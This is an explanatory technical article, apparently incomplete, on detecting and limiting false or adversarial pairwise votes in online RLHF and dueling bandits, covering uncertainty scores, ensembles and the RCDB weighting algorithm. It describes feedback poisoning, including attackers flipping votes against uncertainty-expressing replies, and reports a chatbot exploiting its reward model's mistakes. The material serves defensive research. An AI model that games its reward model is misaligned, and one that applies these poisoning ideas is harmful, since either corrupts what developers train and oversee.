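# Detecting unreliable or adversarial pairwise feedback in online preference learning

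## What makes a comparison unreliable, and why is it hard to tell?

Online preference learning trains a system by repeatedly asking people which of two options they prefer and using their answers to decide what to ask next. Its best-known use is in chatbots, as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers tune a language model toward the replies people choose. Some answers are wrong because people click without reading, and a few lie. These answers are hard to detect because each answer, right or wrong, is recorded as a single 1 or 0.

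### The online loop and its mathematics

A chatbot may sometimes show two replies, A and B, to the same question and ask the user to pick one. Google AI Studio, Google's site for trying out its models, does this, and according to Google's *Feedback* it records both replies along with the vote.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, shows how such votes can improve a chatbot. In its experiment, a language model with nine billion parameters wrote two replies to each prompt and received a choice between them. After every batch of 64 prompts, the algorithm updated a reward model, which predicts the choices, and then adjusted the chatbot toward replies with a high predicted reward before starting the next batch. The best version, which also used the reward model's uncertainty to pick the pairs, needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match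 a conventional method that had used 200,000. The choices came from a simulator (a larger reward model trained on real human feedback), so the result does not cover careless or dishonest users.

Theorists study this loop as a *dueling bandit*. In a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, a learner picks options again and again and finds out only about the ones it picked. In a dueling bandit it picks two and finds out only which one won. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, give every option a hidden reward r and let the outcome depend on the difference:

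P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here σ is an increasing function with values between 0 and 1. The usual choice is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which gives the *Bradley–Terry model*. Two replies with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 0.4 gives the better reply about a 60% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%.

Di and colleagues also assume that the reward is linear. Each reply has a known numerical description f, and r = θᵀf, where the learner has to estimate the weight vector θ. Suppose f records accuracy and brevity, A scores (0.8, 0.3), B scores (0.5, 0.5), and the true weights are θ = (2, 1). Then r(A) = 1.9 and r(B) = 1.5. Only the *feature difference* φ = f(A) − f(B) = (0.3, −0.2) matters for the vote, because the reward gap is θᵀφ = 0.4, which is the 60% case. Real descriptions are much longer and come from a neural network. The assumption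 is still fairly close to practice, because in the plain online version of the method that Asghari and colleagues tested, the last step from network to reward is also linear, though the network beneath it keeps changing.

*Regret* adds up what the learner lost by showing the pairs it showed:

Regret(T) = Σₜ [2r(a*ₜ) − r(aₜ) − r(bₜ)]

where a*ₜ is the best reply available in round t. If a third reply with reward 2.1 was on offer, showing A and B cost 2 × 2.1 − 1.9 − 1.5 = 0.8. Conventions differ here. Oh (2026), in *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays*, puts a factor of ½ in front, which would make it 0.4. Either way the formula contains only true rewards. A false label therefore costs nothing in the round in which it arrives, and does all its damage through the pairs that the learner picks afterwards.

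### Four reasons why a label can look wrong

The simplest reason a comparison can favor the weaker reply is chance. If reply A has a 60% chance of beating reply B, it will lose about four comparisons in ten, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. A learner that discarded those losses as errors would infer that A always wins and badly overestimate the gap between the two replies.

Other labels have no real judgement behind them. They are usually called careless, and *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) lists lapses of attention and unclear guidelines among the causes of carelessness, but carelessness is not the only reason for such labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had scored the identical exchange with a chatbot more than once on a 100-point scale and had given clearly different scores. They found 44 cases. In 25, there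 was little to have an opinion about. One person, for example, rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 14, the person seems to have made up a preference on the spot, as with a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, which got 87 once and 54 another time. Only four looked like careless reading or confusion about the task. The researchers selected the cases for inconsistency and sorted them by their own judgement, so the counts show what kinds of empty answer exist but are weak evidence of how common they are.

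Deliberate flipping is also a realistic worry. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single ordinary user can change a model's responses to everyone else with only prompts and votes.

Users also differ in what they want. One who cares mostly about brevity will pick the shorter reply every time, and each of those labels accurately reflects their preference. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced most disagreements in the preference datasets they examined to factors such as vague requests or the style of the reply, contrary to the common assumption that disagreement is noise. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates systematic from random variation among annotators, and a model can learn the systematic kind. A learner that treats a consistent minority preference as error discards information about what its users like.

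All four causes can produce the same votes. Suppose A has beaten B in 60 of 100 votes, each from a different anonymous user. Every user may lean slightly toward A. They may all firmly prefer A, but 80 clicked at random and half of those chose B. An attacker may have reversed 40 honest votes for A. Or 60 users may want accuracy and 40 brevity, with everyone answering honestly. No test on these 100 votes alone can distinguish these cases. Doing so requires more information, such as votes on other pairs or knowledge of who gave which answer, or an assumption, such as a limit on how many answers can be false.

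### Budgets and adversaries

The theory handles this by assuming that each comparison has a true label. In the model of Di and colleagues, the true label lₜ comes first, and an adversary then decides whether to flip it, so the learner observes either lₜ or 1 − lₜ. The *corruption budget* C is the largest number of flips the adversary can make over the whole run. The idea goes back to *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018), which was motivated by click fraud, such as bots that call up a competitor's advertisement and never click on it. That paper adds up the sizes of changes to numerical rewards. A flip always changes a label by 1, so for comparisons the sum is the number of flips.

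Chance variation in a user's answers doesn't count toward the budget, because σ already accounts for it. Careless clicks do count, but only about half of them, because about 50 of every 100 random clicks will match the answer the user would have given after reading. The model has one θ for everybody, so it can't properly represent a user with different tastes unless the description of each round includes who is asking.

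What an adversary can achieve with C flips depends on what it sees before making them. A *weak adversary* must commit to a plan before the learner picks its options, while a *strong adversary* decides after seeing the chosen pair and the true answer. The strong adversary is the more natural model for a chatbot, since a hostile user reads both replies, knows which is better, and clicks the other.

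*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) also describes the difference between the weak and strong measures in terms of which rounds they count. Suppose a script is set to vote against reply A whenever it appears. The weak measure counts a corruption in every round, even when A doesn't appear. The strong measure counts one only when A appears and the script changes the vote. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022) point out in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* that the strong count can therefore never exceed the weak one. A guarantee against "at most C corruptions" is thus stronger if it holds for the strong measure.

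The strong adversary is dangerous because it can choose when to act. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) describes an adversary that does nothing in most rounds and acts only when the learner picks an option it rarely picks. In that setting, the learner receives numerical rewards for single options, and the standard estimate divides each observed reward by the probability of picking that option. One unit of corruption on an option with a 1% chance of being picked therefore shifts the estimate by 100 units.

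### Why a stream of answers differs from a dataset

Much of the work on bad preference labels concerns datasets that are already complete. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 methods for cleaning such datasets. The methods identify suspect entries and then either remove them or reverse their labels. One way to identify them is to have six reward models vote on each label. This kind of cleaning can be done slowly because the pairs are fixed and a false label is only one bad row among many good ones.

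In online learning, a false label also affects which comparisons are collected later. Lykouris and colleagues illustrate this with a standard algorithm that tries all options in turn and drops one as soon as its average falls clearly below another's. An attacker who corrupts the early rounds can get the best option dropped, and because the algorithm never tries it again, later honest answers can't bring it back. The number of rounds the attacker must corrupt grows only with the logarithm of the total number of rounds, T, so it is only about twice as large for a run of a million rounds as for a run of a thousand.

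A few early votes against replies that admit uncertainty might be enough to make the chatbot stop including such replies in the pairs, and users could then no longer show by their votes that they value them. This can happen without an attacker. Zhang and Tang (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that a chatbot in online training can turn away too early from kinds of reply it has barely tried. Efficient learning probably makes the problem worse. If the chatbot learns as much from 20,000 choices as it otherwise would from 200,000, each choice changes it more, and presumably so does each false one.

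### Detecting a false label and limiting its influence

A detector's *precision* is the share of the labels it flags that are false, and its *recall* is the share of false labels that it flags. Suppose the chatbot collects 1,000 votes on pairs like A and B, where each voter has a 60% chance of choosing the better reply, and 50 of the votes, picked at random, are flipped. A detector that knows the true rewards flags every vote for the weaker reply. On average it flags 410 votes, of which 380 are honest and 30 are flipped, so its precision is 7%. It misses the other 20 flipped votes, which were originally for the weaker reply and now favor the better one, so its recall is 60%. Better knowledge of the rewards would not help, because the detector already has the true ones and honest voters also choose the weaker reply by chance.

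Limiting the influence of a false label is a more modest aim than detecting it. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) defend against a strong adversary by weighting each comparison before its answer is given, with less weight where past comparisons reveal little about the present one. This limits how far a flipped label can move the estimate. But the weight is the same whether the answer is true or flipped, so it cannot distinguish the two, and honest answers to the same question also lose influence. Oh takes a similar approach, in which the learner cannot determine whether an observed label is true and the algorithm does not try to.

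Whether a developer needs a limit or detection depends on what they plan to do next. A limit may be enough to keep the chatbot's estimates sound. Banning an account or reversing a label requires detection with high precision, because reversing an honest label makes it false. Yeh and Li's results suggest how much this precision can matter. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety judgements, they removed the labels that a majority of the six reward models had voted against, and the resulting chatbot's average score rose from 6.3 to 8.5. When they reversed those labels instead, it fell to 3.2. Reversal helped on another dataset, Anthropic-HH, so the danger varies. The scores also measure the finished chatbot, not how many of the flagged labels were false.

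A learner has three signals for either purpose. *Uncertainty* measures how little the past comparisons reveal about the present one, and the learner can compute it before the answer arrives. *Surprise* measures how improbable the answer was under the learner's current prediction. The *source's record* shows how often a person's earlier answers matched the true or consensus preference.

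## How is the uncertainty of a comparison computed from past choices and outcomes?

The learner computes the uncertainty of a comparison from the feature differences of the pairs it has already shown. More careful versions of the calculation also use the learner's current estimate of the rewards, but no version takes into account who will answer.

### The design matrix and the uncertainty score

In the earlier example, each reply has one score for accuracy and one for brevity. A vote on two equally brief replies, with φ = (1, 0), gives evidence only about the weight of accuracy in θ. The *design matrix* adds up how much evidence the learner has in each direction, such as accuracy or brevity.

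Each comparison contributes its outer product φφᵀ. For φ = (0.3, −0.2) this is a two-by-two table with 0.09 and 0.04 on the diagonal and −0.06 in the other two places. Di and colleagues combine these tables into

Σ = λI + Σᵢ wᵢκφᵢφᵢᵀ

The Σᵢ on the right denotes a sum over all earlier comparisons. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number representing the learner's assumptions before the first vote. The constant κ measures how much a single vote reveals about a reward gap. The uncertainty weight wᵢ can reduce the influence of some comparisons, but it equals 1 in everything that follows.

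The *uncertainty score* of a new pair is √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ). Inverting the matrix turns a lot of evidence into a small number.

Suppose λ = 1 and κ = 0.25, and the learner has collected 36 votes on pairs with φ = (1, 0) and none on pairs that differ in brevity. Each vote adds 0.25 to the top left entry, which becomes 1 + 36 × 0.25 = 10. The bottom right entry stays at 1, so Σ = diag(10, 1) and Σ⁻¹ = diag(0.1, 1). Three new pairs then get these scores:

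- φ = (1, 0), a difference in accuracy only: √0.1 = 0.316
- φ = (0, 1), a difference in brevity only: √1 = 1
- φ = (0.6, 0.8), a difference in both: √(0.36 × 0.1 + 0.64 × 1) = 0.822

The learner has never shown a pair like the last one, but part of that pair's difference lies in a direction that past votes already cover well. One vote on this mixed pair would also lower the score of the pure brevity pair, from 1 to 0.93.

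### The same quantity as a posterior variance

Bayesian statistics leads to the same formula and provides a way to interpret it. The learner starts with a bell curve over the possible weights, centered at zero, θ ~ N(0, λ⁻¹I), and narrows it with every vote. The exact updated distribution has no simple form, so statisticians use the *Laplace approximation*, which replaces it with the bell curve that matches it at its peak. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies this method to reward models.

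The most plausible θ minimizes

L(θ) = (λ/2)‖θ‖² − Σᵢ (oᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − oᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ))

where oᵢ is the label the learner received and pᵢ = σ(φᵢᵀθ) is the predicted chance of a 1. The first derivative is λθ + Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)φᵢ, and setting it to zero gives the estimate θ̂. Differentiating again gives

H = λI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)φᵢφᵢᵀ

The labels have dropped out, because in the first derivative each one only multiplies a constant. Close to its minimum, L is roughly a parabola with curvature H, so the posterior is roughly a bell curve centered on θ̂ with covariance H⁻¹. The reward difference of a new pair therefore has the *posterior variance*

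Var(θᵀφ) ≈ φᵀH⁻¹φ

For the logistic function, p(1 − p) is also the slope σ′, so H is the design matrix with the constant κ replaced by the actual slope at each past comparison. The uncertainty score is approximately the posterior standard deviation of the reward difference. In the example, the learner would estimate the reward difference to within about 0.6 for the accuracy pair, but only to within about 2 for the brevity pair.

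The formula includes the slope because votes on lopsided pairs provide little information about the size of the gap. Raising the gap from 0 to 1 moves the better reply's share of the vote from 50% to 73%, a change large enough to detect with a few dozen votes. Raising it from 4 to 5 moves the share only from 98.2% to 99.3%, so a few dozen votes would probably look alike in both cases.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey by statisticians, also treats preference learning as a generalized linear model on feature differences, so that existing methods for confidence intervals carry over. One trap is to calculate the uncertainty of each reply separately and add the two. As *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) spells out for a closely related model, the variance of a difference is

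Var(r(A)) + Var(r(B)) − 2 Cov(r(A), r(B))

and the last term can be most of it. Let A score (0.8, 0.9) and B (0.3, 0.9). With Σ = diag(10, 1), their rewards have variances of 0.874 and 0.819, nearly all of it due to the unknown weight of brevity. But the replies are equally brief, so that weight cancels. The feature difference is (0.5, 0) and its variance is only 0.025. A learner that added the two variances would think it knew almost nothing about a pair it understands quite well.

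### Where past answers enter

Although the labels drop out of H, they still affect it through the slopes, because the learner evaluates each slope at its current estimate. Suppose the 36 votes on the accuracy pair had come out in one of three ways, and the learner uses the full H:

| Votes for the more accurate reply | Estimated gap | Slope at the estimate | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 36 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.316 |
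| 27 of 36 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.349 |
| 36 of 36 | 2.57 | 0.07 | 0.544 |

A unanimous vote leaves the learner less certain than a tie does, because it shows that the gap is large but not how large. False labels can therefore lower the learner's uncertainty. If the honest result is 27 to 9 and an attacker reverses nine of the 27, the result becomes a tie and the uncertainty falls from 0.349 to 0.316. If the attacker reverses all 36 labels, the estimate changes sign but the uncertainty stays the same, because the logistic function has the same slope at −z as at z.

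In the simplest version, labels can't affect the score even through κ, because Di and colleagues define κ as a constant: a lower bound on the slope over all reward gaps that can occur. The example uses 0.25, the slope for evenly matched replies, to keep the numbers easy, but a real lower bound is smaller. If gaps can reach 3, κ is 0.045, and all three rows of the table would have a score of 0.617. If they can reach 6, κ is 0.0025 and the score is 0.96, so the 36 votes barely reduce the uncertainty. Such a score is conservative, but the overestimate grows exponentially with the largest gap.

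Past answers still matter in this version because they determine which pairs the learner shows. The algorithm of Di and colleagues picks the pair that maximizes the sum of the two estimated rewards and a bonus, which is a constant β times the uncertainty score. False votes that lower the estimated weight of brevity would also change the directions in which the design matrix accumulates data. The bonus counteracts this by favoring directions with little data.

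Using earlier outcomes to choose the next comparison also complicates the statistics. The Bayesian calculation remains valid because the learner picks each pair using only what it already knows, so the rule for picking cancels out of the posterior. But the standard proofs that a 95% interval contains the truth 95% of the time assume independent samples. Lu, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback* that the estimates still approach a normal distribution when earlier outcomes decide the next comparison. Their proof covers a scheme that mixes in random choices at the start and then always uses the option that looks best. It also assumes that votes are honest and follow the Bradley–Terry model.

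### Estimating the local curvature

The full H uses the right slopes but takes a lot of computation online. Every vote changes θ̂, which changes every slope, so the learner has to recompute the whole sum. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, leaves the slopes out for this reason.

Di and colleagues propose something in between for the logistic function. When the learner shows a pair, it calculates the largest gap that is still plausible,

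Δ̂ = |φᵀθₜ| + β√(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ)

and gives the comparison the curvature v = max(κ, σ′(Δ̂)). The slope of the logistic function shrinks as the gap grows, so as long as the true gap is no larger than Δ̂, the true slope is at least v. A second matrix, Λ = λI + Σᵢ wᵢvᵢφᵢφᵢᵀ, then takes the place of Σ when the learner chooses pairs. Each vᵢ keeps the value it had when its pair came up, so the learner only ever adds one term.

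Suppose gaps can reach 3, the estimated gap is 0.4 and the margin β√(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ) is 0.6. Then Δ̂ = 1 and v = 0.197, so the comparison gets more than four times the weight it would get with κ = 0.045. Early in a run the margin may be 4, and v then falls back to κ, so the comparison gets no extra weight. The improvement comes later, once the learner mostly shows good replies that are close in reward. It removes the exponential penalty from the part of the regret bound that grows with the number of rounds.

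The drawback is that past labels now influence the matrix through θₜ, and some of them may be false. The constant β allows for the corruption budget C, so the guarantee on v holds for up to C flipped labels. Beyond that number, flipped labels could make a gap look smaller than it is, and the learner would overestimate how much evidence it has.

### How far can one label move the prediction?

Di and colleagues justify their use of the score with a quantity other than the posterior variance. They consider Var(σ(φᵀθₜ) | past), where "past" includes the current pair but not its label, and θₜ is the estimate after the label arrives. Only the new label is unknown, so this variance measures how much that label could change the learner's prediction for the same pair.

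To calculate it, they replace the equation for θₜ with a straight-line approximation around the true weights:

θₜ ≈ oₜH⁻¹φ + terms already known

Here H is the matrix from the Laplace approximation, evaluated at the true weights and with the present comparison included. Write h for φᵀH⁻¹φ. A label of 1 instead of 0 raises the predicted probability by about σ′h. In the running example with even matches, this is 0.25 × 0.098, or 2.4 percentage points, for the accuracy pair. For the brevity pair it is 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 points. (Solving the equation exactly for the brevity pair gives 59.9% after a 1 and 40.1% after a 0, so the approximation is good here.)

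Since the label itself has variance p(1 − p), the variance of the prediction should be

(σ′)² h² p(1 − p)

The published derivation ends with the upper bound (σ′)²h, with h in place of h². One of its intermediate lines also squares the expected label where a variance belongs. The final bound still holds for honest labels and the logistic function, because H already contains the present comparison. This makes p(1 − p)h less than 1, so h²p(1 − p) is less than h. The bound is loose, and it is loosest where the learner has the most data. The bound on the standard deviation is 7.8 points for the accuracy pair, where the actual value is 1.2, and 22 points for the brevity pair, where the actual value is 10.

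The slip makes the two quantities seem more similar than they are. The posterior standard deviation of the reward difference is proportional to the uncertainty score, while the effect of one label grows roughly with the square of the score. If the slopes are equal, a label on a pair with three times the score has about nine times the effect. Both quantities rank pairs in the same order, so the argument still supports being wary of labels on pairs with high scores. Di and colleagues also state that the approximation is only motivation, and their proof relies on the weights, not on this variance.

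### Uncertain outcomes and missing knowledge

A learner can predict a 50% chance because it has too little data to tell which reply people prefer, or because thousands of votes have shown that people are evenly split. The *outcome variance* p(1 − p) is 0.25 in both cases. If the learner collects 3,600 evenly split votes on the accuracy pair instead of 36, the uncertainty score drops from 0.316 to 0.033, but the next vote is still equally likely to go either way.

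*RewardUQ* separates the two with a standard identity. The total variance of the next label is the variance of p across the plausible values of θ, plus the average of p(1 − p) across those values. Researchers call the first part *epistemic* uncertainty, meaning a lack of knowledge, and the second part *aleatoric*, meaning chance. After an 18 to 18 tie on the accuracy pair, the total of 0.25 splits into 0.006 from lack of knowledge and 0.244 from chance. For the untried brevity pair, the same total splits into 0.043 and 0.207. A learner that considers only how close its prediction is to 50% therefore can't distinguish a well-studied tie from an unexplored question. Some reward-modeling methods have this limitation because they measure uncertainty by the gap between two predicted rewards.

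*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) separates the predicted win probability from the amount of evidence behind it by describing the win probability with a Beta distribution. The distribution's mean is the predicted probability, and its concentration reflects the amount of evidence. Beta(2, 2) and Beta(200, 200) both have a mean of 50%, but the standard deviation is 22 percentage points for Beta(2, 2) and 2.5 for Beta(200, 200).

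In H, even matches count the most, because their slope is the highest. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Oh, Park and Paik, 2025) builds a similar matrix but divides each term by the estimated outcome variance, on the grounds that hard comparisons produce noisier feedback. An even match then counts for less than one with a 95% favorite (4 against about 21), whereas in H it counts for more (0.25 against 0.05). This weighting is meant to give a regret bound that improves when outcomes are predictable, and the bound holds under the paper's assumptions. But the inverse of the paper's matrix isn't the posterior variance in a Bradley–Terry model.

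### Neural reward models

Real reward models are neural networks with too many parameters for a full design matrix, whose size grows with the square of the number of parameters. The usual shortcut is to hold every layer but the last fixed and use their output as the description of the reply. The last layer is linear, so the formulas above apply with the network's final internal features in place of accuracy and brevity. When Cercola and colleagues did this for a small language model, about 512 parameters were left, few enough to calculate H exactly.

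The uncertainty score is only as reliable as the features used to compute it. If the network has never learned to represent sarcasm, two replies that differ only in sarcasm have a feature difference near zero, so the score is also near zero and wrongly indicates that the comparison is certain. Online training adds another problem because the features change as the network learns. Oh and colleagues add each feature difference to their matrix as the network computed it at the time, so the sum combines features from many versions of the network. Their proof that this works requires layers whose width grows with the sixth power of the number of rounds. For a thousand rounds that is around 10¹⁸ units, leaving constants aside, so the guarantee doesn't cover any existing network.

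Despite this, last-layer scores can carry useful information. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, trained a reward model with seven billion parameters on labels from a larger "gold" model, then tuned a chatbot to score well on the reward model. As the chatbot learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, the gap between the model's reward and the gold reward widened, and the last-layer score rose with it. However, their matrix sums the features of single replies, while the right matrix for judging whether a comparison is uncertain uses the differences between paired replies. If both replies in every past pair had been equally brief, their matrix would still count them as plenty of data on brevity, even though no vote had ever tested it.

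The main alternative is an *ensemble* of reward models trained from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. The spread of their predictions serves as the uncertainty. *Dropout*, a related method that needs fewer computing resources, switches off random parts of one network several times and compares the results. Ensembles don't need fixed features, but they take more computing resources. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports about 90 gigabytes of storage for ten copies of a two-billion-parameter model. A small ensemble also gives only a rough estimate of the uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a variance estimated from five members has a typical error of 71%, and the same formula gives 47% for ten.

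Ensembles can also raise false alarms when their members' rewards differ only by a constant. Adding 5 to all of a model's rewards doesn't change its predicted votes, so two members can agree on every comparison and still give very different rewards. *RewardUQ* adds a training penalty that keeps rewards centered on zero. Measuring the spread in the difference between the two options' rewards avoids the problem entirely.

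*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents a method that suits online learning. The method finds a small set of directions in which the network's parameters vary most during training, keeps a Gaussian distribution over those directions only, and updates it with each new label without revisiting the old ones. It then selects the pair with the highest *information gain*, which is the unpredictability of the answer minus the unpredictability that would remain if θ were known. A pair already known to be closely matched scores near zero, because knowing θ would barely make the answer more predictable. On simulated control tasks, the method was much faster than four other Bayesian approaches, including ensembles and dropout, and matched or beat them on the number of labels needed and on how well its probabilities fitted the outcomes.

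### How well the neural estimates hold up

No method of estimating uncertainty has been consistently best in comparisons so far. *RewardUQ* tested two kinds of ensemble, dropout, and a Bayesian last layer on models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but an ensemble beat it on one of the three training datasets. The starting network mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the network's features fixed did much better when the network had already been tuned as a reward model than when it was a general language model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) likewise found that ensembles and dropout generally picked out more reliable predictions than random selection did, but not consistently across datasets.

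Both studies used fixed datasets. An online learner reaches cases that its past votes don't cover, and an experiment from a neighboring field suggests that uncertainty estimates get worse there. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) examined ensembles that predict how a physical scene will develop. For predictions one step ahead on familiar scenes, when one prediction from the worst quarter was compared with one from the rest, the ensemble disagreed more on the worse one about 80% of the time. Further ahead, disagreement kept growing but ranked the errors less accurately. Across all steps pooled together, the number of steps ahead ranked the errors as well as disagreement did. These were not reward models, so the numbers don't transfer, but preference learning has the same problem, in that an uncertainty estimate that rises over a training run may reflect little more than how long the run has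 lasted.

For false labels, the most serious weakness is that members of an ensemble can be wrong together. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each member's error into a part c that all J members share and a part u of its own. The error of their average has variance Var(c) + Var(u)/J, while their expected disagreement is Var(u)(J − 1)/J, which doesn't depend on c. With five members, Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.1, the error variance is 1.02 and the disagreement is 0.08. They also prove that no analysis of the scores can recover the shared part without an outside measure of quality or further assumptions. They cite Gleave and Irving (2022), who found that the uncertainty of a reward-model ensemble was only weakly related to its actual error.

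Flipped labels are a likely source of shared error. If five reward models are trained on the same votes, and an attacker has reversed most of the votes on replies that express uncertainty, all five will probably score such replies too low. Because their predictions are similar, the ensemble's estimated uncertainty will be low on the comparisons that the attacker has corrupted the most.

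## How does weighting by uncertainty limit the damage from false labels?

Uncertainty weighting reduces the influence of comparisons with high uncertainty scores. With the right weights, a single false vote can shift the estimate by at most a fixed amount. Di and colleagues based an algorithm on this idea, *robust contextual dueling bandits* (RCDB), and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025.

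### The algorithm step by step

Before it starts, the learner needs the constants λ and κ from the design matrix, the size β of the exploration bonus, and a threshold α for the uncertainty score. It then repeats five steps:

1. Compute the design matrix Σ from the pairs shown so far and their weights.
2. Estimate θ by solving λθ + Σᵢ wᵢ(σ(φᵢᵀθ) − oᵢ)φᵢ = 0.
3. Look at the new prompt and the candidate replies, and show the pair (a, b) with the largest sum of estimated rewards and exploration bonus.
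4. Record the label o, which a strong adversary may have flipped.
5. Give the comparison the weight w = min{1, α/√(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ)}.

Step 2 uses the equation from the Laplace approximation with weights added. A vote with weight 0.5 counts as half a vote. Although step 5 comes after the vote, the formula for the weight doesn't contain the label.

Take the earlier example again, with Σ = diag(10, 1), and set α = 0.5:

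| Replies differ in | Uncertainty score | Weight | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| accuracy only | 0.316 | 1 | 0.316 |
| brevity only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| both | 0.822 | 0.608 | 0.5 |

The last column never exceeds α, and the proof below depends on this. For the brevity pair, an unweighted vote moved the prediction to 59.9% or 40.1%, depending on the answer. A vote with a weight of 0.5 moves it to 55.5% or 44.5%, so flipping the answer changes the prediction by 11 percentage points instead of about 20.

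Because the weight also appears in the design matrix, the learner builds up evidence about brevity more slowly. It needs 17 votes on the brevity pair to bring the score down to 0.5, compared with 12 without weights. Later votes on that pair count in full, but the first 17 keep their reduced weights because the learner never recalculates them.

The weight comes from He and colleagues, who used it in linear bandits with numerical rewards for single options. It is a constant divided by the exploration bonus, capped at 1. Their estimate is a weighted least-squares fit, so each reward shifts the estimate in proportion to the reward's size. With comparisons, the estimate depends on the labels through the curve σ, so Di and colleagues had to extend the proof.

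### Why one flip adds at most α

If we put the true weights θ* into the equation of step 2, the left side won't be exactly zero. The remainder has three sources: the term λθ*, which pulls the estimate toward zero; the chance variation in honest votes; and the flips. A flip in round i changes the label by 1, so it contributes the vector wᵢφᵢ or its negative.

The length of a vector v here is √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v). At the time of the vote, the length of φᵢ is its uncertainty score, so the flip has length wᵢ times that score. If the score is at most α, the weight is 1 and the product is at most α. If the score is higher, the weight is α divided by the score and the product is exactly α. As the learner collects more data, Σ grows and the flip's length can only shrink. By the triangle inequality, C flips together contribute at most αC.

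The argument doesn't depend on which votes the adversary flipped or what it knew when it flipped them, so it holds for a strong adversary. Ni and Lai, who reuse the argument, also stress that the cap holds on every run, whereas bounds on chance variation hold only with high probability.

A bound on the leftover vector also bounds the error in θ, because the slope of σ is at least κ everywhere. A large error in θ would necessarily leave a large remainder. Di and colleagues obtain

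√((θₜ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θₜ − θ*)) ≤ β

with probability at least 1 − δ, where

β = √λ·B + αC + √(d log((1 + 2T/λ)/δ)/κ)

and B is an upper limit on the length of θ*. The number β is the *confidence radius*. The learner's estimate of any reward gap is off by at most β times the uncertainty score of that pair.

With α = 0.5 and five flips, αC is 2.5. If the example's κ of 0.25 is a true lower bound on the slope, the flips can add at most 2.5 × 0.316 = 0.79 to the error in the accuracy pair's gap and 2.5 to the error in the brevity pair's gap. These bounds are large, but they describe the worst an adversary can do, and they shrink as the scores fall.

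Without weights, each flip would contribute its full uncertainty score. If the descriptions of the replies have length at most 1, that score can reach 2/√λ, which is 2 for λ = 1 and 20 for λ = 0.01. The learner would have to allow for C times that amount.

### From the cap to the regret bound

A smaller α makes flips less harmful but also discards more honest information. Di and colleagues set

α = √d/(C√κ)

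so that αC = √(d/κ). The budget C cancels, and the allowance for flips is no larger than the allowance for chance variation that the learner needs anyway. The confidence radius is therefore the same, up to a constant factor, as with no adversary at all.

In the example, with d = 2 and κ = 0.25, α = 0.5 suits a budget of between five and six flips. For 50 flips, α would be 0.057. At the same uncertainty scores, the three weights would be 0.18, 0.06 and 0.07, so the learner would largely ignore even the well-studied pair. A larger budget slows learning but doesn't widen the confidence radius.

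The regret bound follows from three steps:

In a round where the learner shows the pair (a, b), it could have paired the best reply with either a or b, but its selection rule preferred (a, b). The estimated gap for any pair is off by at most β times that pair's score. The loss in that round is therefore at most 2β times the score of (a, b).

In **rounds with full weight**, a comparison with a high score adds evidence in its direction, so later scores in that direction fall. The elliptical potential lemma, a standard result, implies that the sum of the squared scores, each multiplied by wκ and capped at 1, grows only like d log T. If the squares of T numbers sum to d, the numbers sum to at most √(dT). Multiplying by β, which is of order √(d/κ), and by the remaining 1/√κ gives d√T/κ.

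In rounds with reduced weight, w = α/score, so the score equals w × score²/α. By the same lemma, these scores add up to about d/(ακ). Multiplying this sum by β and substituting the value of α gives dC/κ.

The total is

Regret(T) = Õ(d√T/κ + dC/κ)

where Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The important feature is that the two terms add. An earlier weighted method for linear bandits, by Zhao, Zhou and Gu (2021), has a bound of order dC√T, in which the flips multiply the cost of learning. With 10,000 rounds and 50 flips, √T + C is 150, while C√T is 5,000. In the additive bound, flips don't change the order of the regret as long as there are no more than about √T of them.

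The learner has to choose C in advance, and the guarantee lapses if the adversary flips more labels than that.

### The matching lower bound

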